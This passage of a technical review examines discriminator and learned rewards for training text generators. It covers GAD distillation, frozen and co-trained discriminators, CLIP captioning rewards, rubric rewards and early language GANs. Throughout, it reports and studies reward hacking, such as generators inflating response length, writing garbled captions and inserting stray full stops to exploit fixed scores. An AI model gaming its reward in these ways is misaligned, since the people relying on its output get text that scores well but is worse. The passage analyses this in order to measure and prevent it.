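The teacher scored 51.7, slightly less than the largest student. GAD also beat likelihood training for every student on three sets of questions from other sources, where likelihood training sometimes made the student worse. Human annotators compared responses from three of the students and preferred GAD more than half the time in almost all comparisons, and GAD lost less than 30% of the time. When Chi and colleagues replaced the pairwise loss with the classification loss of the original GANs, the smallest Qwen model's score fell from 48.9 to 47.9. A larger discriminator did not help.

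To test a frozen discriminator, Chi and colleagues first trained a student on the teacher's text for one epoch. They then held the student fixed and trained the discriminator on the student's responses for two epochs. Finally, they froze the discriminator and used it as the reward. After about 300 steps, the student began to write excessively long responses of up to 1,300 tokens, about four times the teacher's average of 329. When the discriminator was instead trained alongside the student, they report no sign of reward hacking over thousands of steps.

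The first half of this result is convincing, since a fourfold increase in length is clearly not better imitation of the teacher. It also fits the mathematics. The frozen discriminator was trained only on responses from before the reward training, when students of this kind produced responses about as long as the teacher's. Its negatives probably included no rambling answers of 1,300 tokens. Chi and colleagues do not investigate why it scored such answers highly.

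The claim that co-training prevented reward hacking is weaker. Chi and colleagues saved the student every 50 steps and, for each experiment, reported the version with the highest GPT-4o score among those with an acceptable response length. They don't define "acceptable" or say how many versions they rejected. If a student's responses became far too long late in training, an earlier version could therefore still supply a good score for the table. The selected students' responses also grew longer, as in the run with the frozen discriminator, though by much less. On this test set, all five students write between 13% and 33% more than the teacher, whereas after likelihood training their responses were as long as the teacher's or slightly shorter. GPT-4o was prompted to consider level of detail, among other things, so longer answers may account for part of the higher scores.

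The two discriminators differed in how they had been trained, as well as in whether they kept learning. One had trained for two epochs against a fixed student, which may have made it overconfident, while the other had trained alongside its student from the start.

### A length shortcut in plain view

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) reports a more closely matched test. Its discriminator is a logistic regression, which is simple enough to inspect. The inputs are eight numbers that describe the response, plus their squares and products, but not the text itself. The eight numbers are another language model's ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness, the proportions of five topics, and the length. The discriminator estimates the probability that the response is one of 4,000 demonstrations by GPT-5.1. Half of the demonstrations are for adults and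 half for children, with a separate discriminator for each audience. The generator is a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters.

Response length and its square both had positive weights. For the adult discriminator, these two terms alone multiply the odds of "demonstration" by about ten when a response grows from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the products of length with other features change the total. The demonstrations averaged 532 tokens, and neither term lowers the score when a response exceeds that length.

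The generator trained on the demonstrations before reward training began. With a frozen discriminator, its average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens. When the discriminator kept retraining on recent responses, the average grew only from 553 to 648.

By the end of training, the frozen discriminator ranked a demonstration above a generated response in only 7.6% of random pairs. It usually scored generated text as more like a demonstration than the actual demonstrations, a clear sign of reward hacking. The updated discriminator stayed close to chance, at 54%.

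Quality fell as well. Wiliński and colleagues had another language model compare each generator's responses with those of the original Qwen model. Excluding ties, the generator won 79.0% of these comparisons before the reward training, 58.1% after training with the frozen discriminator and 85.8% after training with the updated one. Training with the frozen discriminator therefore undid much of what the generator had learned from the demonstrations.

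But length did not run away when Wiliński and colleagues started from the original Qwen model instead, and the updated version's 53.4% win rate against the frozen one was inconclusive. When they removed length from the features, the win rates from the first starting point were 83.7% for the frozen version and 84.6% for the updated one. From the original model, they were 83.2% and 84.6%. The damage therefore depended on length, which the generator could easily push far beyond the demonstrations. These results do not measure variation between training runs, so a repeat might turn out differently. Removing length is also impossible for a discriminator like that of Chi and colleagues, which reads the whole response and can detect its length in many ways.

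### Fixed fluency and image-text scores

Other fixed scores have the same weakness, even if they were not trained to distinguish human from generated text. In *Keep it Simple*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) trained a model to rewrite news paragraphs in plainer language. The reward was the product of scores for simplicity, fluency and content preservation. At first, they used a fixed language model to score fluency, giving full marks if the new paragraph was at least as probable per word as the original and a lower score otherwise.

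"Keep It Simple" warns that a generator can learn to exploit the flaws of a fixed fluency score, for instance by altering capitalization. Its method therefore adds a discriminator that learns to tell original paragraphs from generated ones and trains again whenever 2,000 new examples have accumulated. The paper's experiments don't isolate the discriminator's effect, because they either keep both fluency scores or remove both.

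The version without either fluency score shows how a generator exploits a fixed formula. The simplicity score relies partly on the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, which falls as sentences get shorter. The generator inserted full stops mid-sentence, producing text that the formula rates as very easy to read, such as "NASA's Curiosity rover. celebrated. A major milestone".

*Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) describes a similar remedy in music. A model that accompanies a live musician trains alongside a discriminator that learns to recognize real chord sequences. The discriminator stops updating whenever the model's recent scores fall below a threshold, so that it doesn't get too far ahead of the model.

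CLIPScore is an attractive fixed reward for captioning because it agrees with human ratings. Cho, Yoon and colleagues (2022) trained a captioner on it with SCST in *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward*. One caption of an airport began sensibly, with rows of planes outside a terminal window, but ended in "motion position area motionn". CLIPScore rose from 0.758 after likelihood training to 0.860, while CIDEr fell by about 90%, from 110.3 to 11.2, a much larger drop than is normal for detailed captions.

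A retrieval model given these garbled captions ranked the right photograph first 42.5% of the time, compared with 29.5% for human captions. However, the retrieval model and the reward both used CLIP, so this result is not independent of the reward.

Cho and colleagues fixed the grammar by adding a second score to the reward. The score came from a small classifier on top of CLIP's text encoder, trained to tell human captions from copies corrupted by repeating, removing, inserting, swapping and shuffling words. With this addition, CIDEr recovered to 71.0, and the airport caption became "a lot of airplanes parked on a wet airport terminal". Human raters preferred the new captions to those of a CIDEr-trained captioner by 51.0% to 30.8%, and to those of a likelihood-trained captioner by 49.0% to 41.8%. The remaining comparisons were ties.

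The grammar classifier stayed fixed while the captioner trained on it, so it was in effect a frozen discriminator, with corrupted captions as its negative examples. It reduced the captioner's exploitation of another fixed score.

### A frozen discriminator that still helped

Moratelli and colleagues took this idea further in 2024 by using captioners to produce the bad examples. They trained one captioner on CLIPScore and another on PAC-S, the forerunner of PAC-S++, using versions of both scores that also use the human captions. Both captioners learned to exploit their rewards. They then collected a caption from each captioner for every training picture and used these as negatives to train CLIP further. In each batch of $N$ pictures, they trained CLIP to match every picture with its human caption among $3N$ candidates, $N$ human and $2N$ from the two captioners. They froze this further-trained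 CLIP and used it as the reward for a new captioner, which they call Self-Cap.

| Reward | CIDEr | Repeated words per caption |
|---|---|---|
| None (likelihood training only) | 112.4 | 1.5 |
| CLIPScore | 1.1 | 11.2 |
| PAC-S | 40.7 | 5.1 |
| Frozen discriminator (Self-Cap) | 81.4 | 2.6 |

Self-Cap's captions are far less garbled than those produced by training on either of the original scores. The PAC-S captioner places a young man with a game controller in "the living room area area", while Self-Cap's sentence for the same picture is grammatical apart from an odd preposition. Self-Cap also had the highest CIDEr of the three CLIP-based rewards on three other image datasets. Moratelli and colleagues report no human ratings, and they measured descriptiveness with CLIP, from which the discriminator derives, so the evidence for better grammar is stronger than the evidence for better content.

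Light training can't fully explain why freezing did so little harm here, because the captioners trained on the original scores began to exploit them within a few steps. If the new discriminator had an equally obvious weakness, Self-Cap would probably have learned to exploit it too.

The choice of negatives is a better explanation. The frozen discriminator of Chi and colleagues learned from the output of an ordinary student that had not yet been optimized for any score. Moratelli and colleagues used captions from models that had already been optimized for CLIP-based scores and had exploited some of their weaknesses, so the discriminator learned to give low scores to the kind of text that the next captioner would otherwise drift towards. If such training lowered the malformed caption's reward from 0.95 to 0.2 in the example of the three tennis captions, its share at $\beta = 0.05$ would fall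 from 94% to less than one in 100,000.

A comparison of different negatives supports this explanation. Moratelli and colleagues also made negatives by hand, repeating, removing, swapping or replacing words in human captions to imitate the usual failures.

| Negatives used to train the discriminator | CIDEr of the new captioner |
|---|---|
| Corrupted human captions | 41.2 |
| Captions from the CLIPScore captioner | 57.3 |
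| Captions from the PAC-S captioner | 78.9 |
| Captions from both captioners | 81.4 |
| Captions from both, plus corrupted human captions | 60.4 |

Moratelli and colleagues found that real errors worked much better than imitations, and that adding the imitations did harm. This is hard to reconcile with the success of Cho and colleagues, whose grammar classifier learned only from corrupted captions. One difference is that Cho and colleagues added a separate grammar score to an image-text score, whereas Moratelli and colleagues used a single score for both. Corrupted captions may help teach grammar on its own but distort a score that must also measure how well the caption matches the picture, though neither study tests this.

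Reward models trained on human preferences offer some indirect support. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) describes training reward models on adversarial examples, which are texts built to fool them, and then using their scores to train a language model. A second language model, acting as judge, rated the resulting responses better than those from an ordinary reward model, and the generator also stayed closer to its reference model. Making the adversarial training stronger than a medium level brought no clear further gain.

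Moratelli and colleagues in effect carried out one large round of the cycle that co-training repeats continually, in which a generator exploits the score and the discriminator learns to reject the resulting text. Stopping after one round avoids the problems of continued updating, but the discriminator is only trained against weaknesses that the earlier captioners had found. Self-Cap still repeats more words than a likelihood-trained captioner, 2.6 per caption against 1.5. Some of this repetition may be harmless, since more detailed captions contain more repeated words such as "a". Moratelli and colleagues did not train the discriminator again on Self-Cap's own captions, so it is unknown whether a second round would have removed the remaining repetition.

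## What goes wrong when the discriminator is updated together with the generator?

With a co-trained discriminator, a trick usually stops working once the discriminator has seen enough examples of it. But continual updating makes the reward unstable. Each change in the generator changes the scores the discriminator should give. Text the generator no longer writes drops out of the discriminator's training data, and the differences the discriminator measures shrink as generated text approaches human text.

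### A target that moves

In the example with responses A and B, the generator starts by giving A 20% of the time, and the correct gap between the scores is 2.77. That gap falls to zero when the generator matches the teacher's 80%. If the discriminator is slow to update and still scores A higher, the generator may go on to 95%, where the correct gap is log(0.8/0.95) − log(0.2/0.05), or −1.56. The discriminator must then learn to score B higher, and once it does, the generator may drop below 80% before the discriminator adjusts again.

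GRPO makes it harder for training to settle because it divides by the spread of scores within a group. If a group contains only A's and B's, the advantages depend on the sign of the gap between their scores but not on its size. When the generator produces A 81% of the time, the correct gap is −0.06. Yet in a group of six A's and two B's, each A gets an advantage of −0.58 and each B gets 1.73, the same as with a gap of −2.77. SCST's advantage is a plain difference between log scores, so it would shrink as the generator approached the target. Small learning rates limit the swings under either method.

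The number of updates each model gets also matters. GANs often update the discriminator five to ten times for each generator update. *OptAGAN* (Tirotta and Lodi, 2021) compared such a fixed schedule with an adaptive one, which updates the model whose loss has recently changed more in relative terms. At the start of training, a weight corrects an imbalance in the number of updates. The generator and discriminator work on vectors that represent whole sentences, and a separate decoder turns the vectors into words.

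The adaptive schedule reduced the Fréchet distance, a measure of how far the generated sentences as a group are from real ones, from 1.15 to 0.78 on news sentences and from 2.30 to 1.91 on COCO captions, but increased it from 1.42 to 1.76 on a third collection. OptAGAN also fine-tunes its decoder with a policy gradient, but the reward there is BLEU, so that stage is not evidence about discriminator rewards.

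### Failures that drop out of the training data

Ma and colleagues describe a generator that responds to a prompt with a correct answer, a hallucination or an unhelpful refusal. Suppose the teacher gives 80% correct answers, 10% hallucinations and 10% refusals. The generator used to hallucinate 60% of the time, but after some updates it gives 30% correct answers, 10% hallucinations and 60% refusals.

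A discriminator that learns only from the latest responses should score the three kinds of response at log(0.8/0.3) = 0.98, log(0.1/0.1) = 0 and log(0.1/0.6) = −1.79. In a group with one response of each kind, GRPO turns these scores into advantages of 1.09, 0.24 and −1.33. The refusal scores so much lower than the others that the hallucinated answer gets a positive advantage, and the update makes it slightly more probable.

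That result assumes an optimal discriminator. In practice, the discriminator is now trained on few hallucinated answers, so its scores for them are noisier. If the generator stops hallucinating altogether, nothing in the loss keeps those scores low, and the discriminator may have to relearn to reject hallucinations when they return.

*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin et al., 2026) reports a related problem with a different kind of learned reward. One language model reads the context of a missing piece of text and writes a rubric of grading criteria, and a second model grades the text against it. The learned part is the instruction for writing rubrics, which an optimizer model revises to widen the gap between the grades given to expert human writing and to the generator's writing.

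Li and colleagues used this reward to train Qwen3.5-27B to write missing sections of scientific papers. They learned one set of rubrics against the original model, trained the model on it, and then learned a second set against the trained model. After training on both sets, they learned a third set to use only for testing. The table gives the grades, scaled so that the human-written sections get 10.

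| Generator | First rubrics | Second rubrics | Third rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| After training on the first rubrics | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| After training on the first and second | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |

Training on the first rubrics raised the generator's grade on them well above the human level, while its grade on the second rubrics fell from 10.4 to 7.0. Part of this fall is due to the design of the second rubrics, which the optimizer wrote to find faults in this particular generator. But the original model did not have those faults to the same degree, so training probably made some aspects of the writing worse.

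The next round of training kept the first rubrics in the reward alongside the second, and no grade fell. Without a run on the second rubrics alone, it is unclear whether keeping the first ones was the reason.

### A pool of past comparisons

Ma and colleagues apply the same idea to the discriminator's training data in a method they call persistent-negative adversarial distillation. They compare it with GAD, which trains the discriminator only on the latest responses. Their method keeps a pool of 4,096 past comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, the teacher's response and the generator's response. Half of each batch of 256 comparisons comes from this pool. The pooled comparisons replace fresh ones, so the discriminator does no more training than before. The generator still learns only from its own latest responses.

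If $g$ is the generator's current distribution and $h$ the distribution of past responses in the pool, the negatives now follow

$$q = \tfrac{1}{2}\,g + \tfrac{1}{2}\,h,$$

and $q$ takes the place of $g$ in the density ratio. In the example with A and B, suppose the responses in the pool are half A and half B. The negatives are then 35% A and 65% B, and the gap between the optimal scores falls from 2.77 to

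$$\log\frac{0.8}{0.35} - \log\frac{0.2}{0.65} = 2.01.$$

Ma and colleagues present this reward as less sensitive to a single snapshot of the generator. But when there are only two kinds of response, GRPO cancels the difference between 2.77 and 2.01, so the generator's update stays the same.

The pool does change the update in the example with the hallucinated answer. If the pool contains 30% correct answers, 60% hallucinations and 10% refusals, the combined negatives are 30% correct answers, 35% hallucinations and 35% refusals. In the same order, the optimal scores are then 0.98, −1.25 and −1.25, and the advantages are 1.41, −0.71 and −0.71. The update therefore lowers the probability of the hallucinated answer instead of raising it.

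But the generator in this example already hallucinates only as often as the teacher, so the pool pushes it further than imitation requires. This is a bias, and Ma and colleagues show when it is worth accepting. If the reward learned from fresh responses is correct on average, its mean squared error is just its variance, $V_{\text{fresh}}$. With the pool the error is $V_{\text{pool}} + B^2$, where $B^2$ measures the bias. The pool therefore gives a more accurate reward if

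$$V_{\text{fresh}} - V_{\text{pool}} > B^2.$$

This is a condition rather than a finding, since they measured neither side of it.

The pool also discards its oldest comparisons first and covers only the last 16 updates, about 2% of a 748-update run. This limits the bias, because if the generator stops changing, the pool soon contains only its current kind of text. But if a failure disappears and returns 100 updates later, neither the pool nor the fresh responses contain examples of it just before it returns.

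Ma and colleagues tested the method by training two generators, with three random seeds for each method. Both methods had the same starting point within each pair of runs. Three language models then graded the responses against reference answers, with 50 meaning equal grades. The table gives averages over four sets of prompts.

| Generator | Judge | Before training | GAD | With the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
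| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Qwen2.5-72B | 48.1 | 48.7 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Qwen3.5-27B | 41.5 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Gemma-3-27B | 42.4 | 45.1 | 47.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Qwen2.5-72B | 46.0 | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Qwen3.5-27B | 37.5 | 41.6 | 42.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Gemma-3-27B | 39.8 | 43.1 | 45.1 |

The pool adds 1.0 to 2.0 points to GAD's averages. If the reference answer gets 8 on the judges' ten-point scale, a rise from 48.7 to 49.9 means that the generator's grade rises from about 7.6 to 8.0.

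The pool does better in all 24 combinations of generator, judge and prompt set, but these combinations share prompts and responses, so they are far from independent tests. Because the judges agree, the gain is less likely to come from one judge's bias, but the judges could share a bias, such as one toward longer answers. Ma and colleagues do not report response lengths.

The discriminator's accuracy on fresh responses was also steadier with the pool. In one pair of runs, its standard deviation over time was 0.068 with the pool and 0.087 without it, its lowest value was 0.461 rather than 0.414, and it fell below chance once rather than six times. Even without the pool, accuracy was rarely below chance, since six dips in 748 updates is under 1%. Each generator also wrote its own test responses, so the difference in steadiness does not reflect the discriminator alone. A generator that changed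 more steadily would produce the same pattern.

The common probe avoids this problem because both final discriminators scored the same responses. But it cannot show whether the pool reduced score drift during training. Ma and colleagues also do not claim that the difference between the two discriminators explains the better responses.

### Nearly equal scores within a group

As the generator approaches the teacher, all the optimal scores for a prompt become equal. The experiments of Ma and colleagues did not reach that point. The discriminator could still tell the generator's text from the teacher's quite easily, with an average accuracy of 89% without the pool and 90% with it.

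Even when the discriminator is updated together with the generator, it may give the generator little useful information. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that GAD trains its discriminator to separate the teacher's responses from the generator's, while GRPO uses only the score differences among the generator's own responses. A discriminator can separate teacher from generator well and still give all eight responses in a group nearly the same score.

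The loss even favors this. If the teacher's response scores $D_T$ and the generator's responses score $D_1, \dots, D_N$ with mean $\bar D$, then

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log\big(1 + e^{D_i - D_T}\big) \;\ge\; \log\big(1 + e^{\bar D - D_T}\big),$$

with equality only if all the $D_i$ are the same. For example, let the teacher's response score 3. If two generated responses score 0 and 2, the average loss is 0.18. If both score 1, it is 0.13.

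This is consistent with the density-ratio result, by which A should score well above B, because the inequality applies with the teacher's score held fixed. In the example, the teacher also gives response A, so a discriminator that lowers A's score also lowers the score of most of the teacher's responses. Long responses almost never repeat word for word, so their scores differ only to the extent that the discriminator recognizes some as more like the teacher's text than others.

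When the scores are close, small errors can change their order. Cui and colleagues show that the order is guaranteed to be correct only if the smallest gap between scores exceeds twice the largest possible error. Scores of 1.00 and 1.02 can swap places if each may be off by 0.02. GRPO then rescales the differences between scores to a standard size, so the generator learns as much from an accidental order as from a meaningful one.

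Cui and colleagues measured how common such groups are in a GAD run of 1,500 updates with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. They counted a group as flat if the standard deviation of its scores was less than 15% of the standard deviation of all scores at that step. The share of flat groups stayed nearly constant, at 8.57% in the first third of training, 8.69% in the second and 8.48% in the last. By this measure, the scores did not become harder to tell apart as the generator improved.

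Adding 5% noise left the order of 96.7% of response pairs unchanged. With 10% noise, the top-ranked response changed in about a fifth of the groups. Because the noise was artificial, these figures show how sensitive the ranking is to noise, not how often real errors change it.

Their remedy has two parts. A penalty in the discriminator's loss pulls the eight scores in a group towards the spacing of a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 1. The advantage calculation then raises each standardized score to the power 1.5, keeping its sign, which enlarges the bigger differences. The share of flat groups fell below 2% in each third of the run, and every remaining one contained eight identical responses.

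On the main test set, four generators scored 1.3 to 2.6 points higher than they did with GAD. Generating 16 responses per prompt instead of eight hardly improved GAD's score, which rose from 42.57 to 42.71 for the smallest generator.

The penalty favors the same spread of scores even when all the responses are equally good. It can make their ranking more repeatable without making it more correct. With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the penalty alone scored 47.52 after one epoch of adversarial training, below GAD's 48.44. After two epochs it scored 49.60, above GAD's 48.52, which suggests that the ranking contains useful information the generator had not been getting.

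### When the gap between human and generated text closes

Li and colleagues saw a learned reward lose its ability to separate human from generated text. In a small experiment on continuing literary stories, they trained the rubric writer and the story writer at the same time. The rubric writer's reward was the gap in grades between the human continuation and the generated one. They report that this gap collapsed during training, but give no values.

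When Li and colleagues trained rubrics together with a story writer, the rubrics eventually stopped showing a gap between its stories and the human continuations. A large gap remained on an unchanged set of rubrics from an earlier experiment, where the story writer improved from 2.8 to 6.0 while the human continuations got 10. So a closed gap on the co-trained rubrics may not mean that the story writer has caught up with the human authors, although Li and colleagues stop their main procedure when new rubrics no longer show one.

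Li and colleagues call the result positive, and an improvement of 3.2 points on rubrics not used in training is good evidence that the stories got better, though not that they became as good as the human ones. These unchanged rubrics may exaggerate the remaining gap, because an optimizer had selected them for favoring human writing. Training on the same rubrics without co-training gave 8.2, but that score has an advantage because it was measured on the rubrics used as the reward.

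The gap between the scores of human and generated text can also close because the judge is too weak to detect the difference. Li and colleagues had several models grade human and generated stories with learned rubrics. The weakest, Qwen3.5-27B, preferred the generated stories by 0.55 points on average, while the stronger judges all preferred the human ones. The stories and the method of producing the rubrics were the same for every judge, so similar rewards for the two kinds of text may reflect the judge's limits more than the quality of the writing.

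### GPT-2 and the repeated "a"

An older case shows that training can collapse within a few epochs even when the discriminator is updated. DP-GAN, a 2018 system, rewards each word as well as the whole sentence to discourage dull, repetitive text. In *Stochastic Parrots Looking for Stochastic Parrots*, Da Silva Gameiro, Kucharavy and Guerraoui (2023) replaced its generator with GPT-2, a 117-million-parameter language model, and trained it from scratch on 10,000 COCO captions.

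After one epoch of adversarial training, the most probable second word of a caption was "woman", at 46%. After two epochs it was "a", at 66%. After three, the probability of "a" was 99%, and GPT-2 generated nothing but "a". The table gives the discriminator's rewards for one sampled caption from each stage.

| Epoch | Caption | Reward for the first "a" | Rewards for the other words |
|---|---|---|---|
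| 0 | a woman is walking across the street | 868 | 0.01 to 1.8 |
| 1 | a large gray airplane flying through the sky | 869 | 1.7 to 11 |
| 2 | a a a a a a a | 870 | 0.03 to 0.6 |

The generator collapsed into repeated words even though the discriminator gave those words very low rewards. The rewards add up to 914 for the airplane caption and 871 for the repeated "a". Because the generator did not collapse into text that scored better, this failure is not reward hacking by the definition used here.

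Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues suspect that the enormous reward for the first "a" overwhelmed the other rewards. A high reward in that position is reasonable because almost every COCO caption begins with "a". But GPT-2 uses the same parameters at every position, so a very large reward for "a" at the start of a caption can also raise its probability elsewhere. When the researchers removed the opening "a" from the training captions, GPT-2 repeated other frequent words instead, such as "the" or "woman".

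Model size and data also mattered. A GPT-2 with 7 million parameters repeated some words but did not collapse into a single one. A 23-million-parameter version trained on a much larger news collection neither collapsed nor improved. These models are small by current standards, and later methods standardize rewards within a group, which would prevent a single reward of 870 from dominating. The case is therefore mainly a warning about the scale of rewards. Response length provides better evidence that updating the discriminator does not prevent exploitation. Chi and colleagues updated their discriminators, and their generators still wrote longer responses than the teacher.

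### Settling on a shared error

A discriminator can correct only the differences it detects. The two models could therefore reach a stable state in which human and generated text score the same but an error remains, as in the earlier example of a discriminator that measures only length.

Such an error is more likely when the discriminator and generator share a starting point or design. Chi and colleagues start the discriminator as a copy of the generator, and the captioners and discriminators of Dognin and colleagues process photographs with the same type of network. If the generator has learned to treat a false claim as true, its copy may do the same. The discriminator may still detect the error, because it goes on to learn from text that the generator did not write and because recognizing a mistake can be easier than avoiding it.

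Li and colleagues trained a story-writing model on fixed rubrics, which raised its grade from 2.8 to 8.2 but also lengthened its average sentence from 13.4 words to 27.1, far beyond the human average of 17.1. When they added a second reward that measures features such as sentence length with ordinary code, the average fell to 19.7 and the grade stayed at 8.2. The language model that graded the stories was evidently insensitive to sentence length. New rubrics would probably not have corrected the problem as long as the same kind of model applied them, though the experiment did not test this because it never updated the rubrics.

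A discriminator trained from scratch on the finished generator's text would test the argument. If it had a different design and plenty of examples but still did no better than chance on new text, an important shared error would be unlikely. In Ma and colleagues' runs, the GAD discriminators had not reached this kind of shared equilibrium, since they still recognized the teacher's text about nine times in ten.

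The third set of rubrics for the scientific papers comes closest to such a test. Li and colleagues learned it against the generator after its last round of training. The generator scored 11.3 and 10.4 under the two sets used in training, above the human authors, but 9.6 under the new set, slightly below them. This is evidence against a large error that only the earlier rubrics missed. It is weaker evidence against errors that all three sets miss because they came from the same procedure. Running a repaired program, or checking a caption against a list of what the photograph contains, can expose such errors without relying on another model's judgment of the writing.

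## Do discriminator rewards produce better text by other measures?

A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, so quality on such tasks can be measured independently of any discriminator. Researchers have only recently tried discriminator rewards on these tasks. From 2018 to 2020 they mostly tested them on sentence generators, which receive no picture or prompt and produce sentences like those in a collection. No particular sentence is the right one, so a fair test has to look at the generator's output as a whole, which the early tests did not do.

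### One good sentence, over and over

SeqGAN came with two tests that later systems copied. In the synthetic test, a network with random weights, called the oracle, generates the training data, so researchers can calculate how probable each sentence from the trained generator is under the oracle. The other test uses BLEU with a whole collection of human text as the reference. Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018) point out in *Language GANs Falling Short* that a generator that repeats one good sentence gets a perfect BLEU score, and one that repeats one probable sequence scores very well on the oracle test.

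They showed how easy this is to exploit by changing the temperature $\alpha$ of an ordinary likelihood-trained model. The temperature changes the probability $p_i$ of each next word to

$$p_i(\alpha) = \frac{p_i^{1/\alpha}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\alpha}}.$$

If "racket", "bat" and "ball" have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. At a temperature near zero, the model always picks the most probable word. The table gives the negative log-likelihood from the oracle test, where lower is better. RankGAN, LeakGAN and IRL-GAN are successors of SeqGAN.

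| Generator | Negative log-likelihood under the oracle |
|---|---|
| SeqGAN | 8.74 |
| RankGAN | 8.25 |
| LeakGAN | 7.04 |
| IRL-GAN | 6.91 |
| Likelihood training, temperature 1 | 9.40 |
| Likelihood training, temperature 0.4 | 5.50 |
| Likelihood training, temperature 0.001 | 4.58 |

Lowering the sampling temperature to 0.001 moves the likelihood-trained model from last place in the table to first without further training, but the model then writes practically the same sequence every time. A model trained on news and sampled at temperature 0 produced only one sentence, which began "The company's shares rose 1.5 percent to 1.81 percent".

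### The temperature sweep

Measuring diversity as well is an obvious remedy. Self-BLEU does this by comparing generated sentences with one another, so a high value means repetitive output. But if one generator has better sentences and another has more varied ones, the two numbers don't show which is better, because a change of temperature can trade one for the other. The temperature sweep of Caccia and colleagues removes this ambiguity:

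1. Generate a set of sentences from each model at each of several temperatures.
2. Measure the quality and the diversity of every set.
3. Plot the sets, so that each model traces a curve from varied, poor text to repetitive, good text.
4. Compare the curves at equal diversity, or at equal quality.

A model is better overall if its curve shows higher quality at every level of diversity. If the curves cross, the better model depends on how much diversity the user needs.

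On COCO captions, LeakGAN and the likelihood-trained model had identical BLEU scores at each sequence length from two to five words, so their variety can be compared at equal quality without a temperature sweep. The likelihood-trained model was more varied, with a self-BLEU of 0.38 for five-word sequences against LeakGAN's 0.51. On EMNLP2017 News, a collection of news sentences, the likelihood-trained model at temperature 0.8 beat LeakGAN on both BLEU and self-BLEU. SeqGAN was more varied than either, but its BLEU was only 0.09, against 0.32 for the likelihood-trained model, so comparing them required the sweep. In that sweep, likelihood training came out ahead of every GAN that used a policy gradient.

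Caccia and colleagues also built their own GAN from the best available techniques and tried 300 settings for it on each dataset, six times as many as for the likelihood-trained model, but the GAN still did worse. The result held when they replaced BLEU with scores from language models. To measure quality, they scored the generated sentences with a model trained on human text. To measure diversity, they trained a new language model on the generated sentences and tested it on human text, which it predicts poorly if the generated sentences lack variety.

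The generator's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability, dropped sharply as soon as the adversarial stage began. An optimal discriminator would counteract this by scoring overused sentences lower, but the reward stays fixed between discriminator updates. The GANs landed on the worse side of the curve that the likelihood-trained model traces as its temperature varies, so adversarial training did not merely act like a lower temperature.

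Caccia and colleagues conclude that exposure bias, the usual argument for adversarial training, did less harm than the difficulty of adversarial training itself. But their measures of quality are rough. When they set the temperature so that a likelihood-trained model matched human text on BLEU, its sentences were often incoherent. They got consistently good sentences only after lowering the temperature until BLEU was twice the human value.

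### Repeated runs and a distance between collections

Another weakness of the early comparisons was that they reported only the best run of each system. In *On Accurate Evaluation of GANs for Language Generation*, Semeniuta, Severyn and Gelly (2018) tried 100 random settings for each type of generator, retrained each type seven times with its best settings, and reported the average and spread of the results. They used 600,000 short sentences from SNLI, a dataset built for research on logical inference.

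They also adapted the Fréchet distance from image research. A separate network turns each sentence into a vector, or embedding, that reflects its meaning. The distance compares the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the vectors for real sentences ($r$) and generated ones ($g$):

$$\lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big).$$

If each sentence is represented by one number, the distance is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Suppose real sentences have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A generator that repeats one sentence whose number is 0 has a standard deviation of 0, so its distance is 1. A generator with the right mean and a standard deviation of 0.4 has a distance of 0.36. Repetition therefore raises the distance even if every sentence is good.

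Semeniuta and colleagues tested the Fréchet distance by removing whole topics from a set of human sentences. The distance rose steeply, while BLEU and self-BLEU did not reflect the loss. Shuffling words affected the distance less than it affected BLEU, so the distance is better for detecting missing content than bad grammar.

The table gives some of the results. For each system, three raters scored each of 200 sentences from 1 to 5 for grammar and clarity. Real sentences averaged 4.27.

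| Generator | BLEU-4 | Fréchet distance | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood training | 0.204 | 0.273 | 3.37 |
| SeqGAN, one reward per sentence | 0.225 | 0.316 | 3.49 |
| SeqGAN, a reward at every word | 0.192 | 0.364 | 3.27 |
| SeqGAN with completions | 0.213 | 0.348 | 2.78 |
| GAN with blended words | 0.197 | 1.464 | 1.40 |

The last system has nearly the same BLEU as likelihood training, although its output includes "a little girl is wearing dogss". The simplest SeqGAN has the highest human rating, but its lead of 0.12 is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.22 across its seven retrainings. The raters saw one sentence at a time, so they could not notice repetition across sentences. Semeniuta and colleagues conclude that no GAN convincingly beat likelihood training, which did not convincingly beat the simplest SeqGAN either. Completions, which SeqGAN introduced to give credit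 to individual words, did not help here.

When they chose settings by Fréchet distance, the best generator was the one that adversarial training had changed least, because it used the lowest learning rate after likelihood training. Caccia and colleagues saw the same pattern in their own GAN. Both studies used small recurrent networks, and neither tested generators that respond to a picture or prompt.

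### ScratchGAN: no likelihood training at all

The value of adversarial training is hard to judge if the best GANs barely change from their starting point. De Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues (2019) avoided this problem in *Training Language GANs from Scratch* by leaving out likelihood training. Their discriminator scores the sentence so far after each word, giving the generator a reward of $2D - 1$, between −1 and 1. An early generator can therefore be rewarded for a plausible opening even if the rest of the sentence is incoherent.

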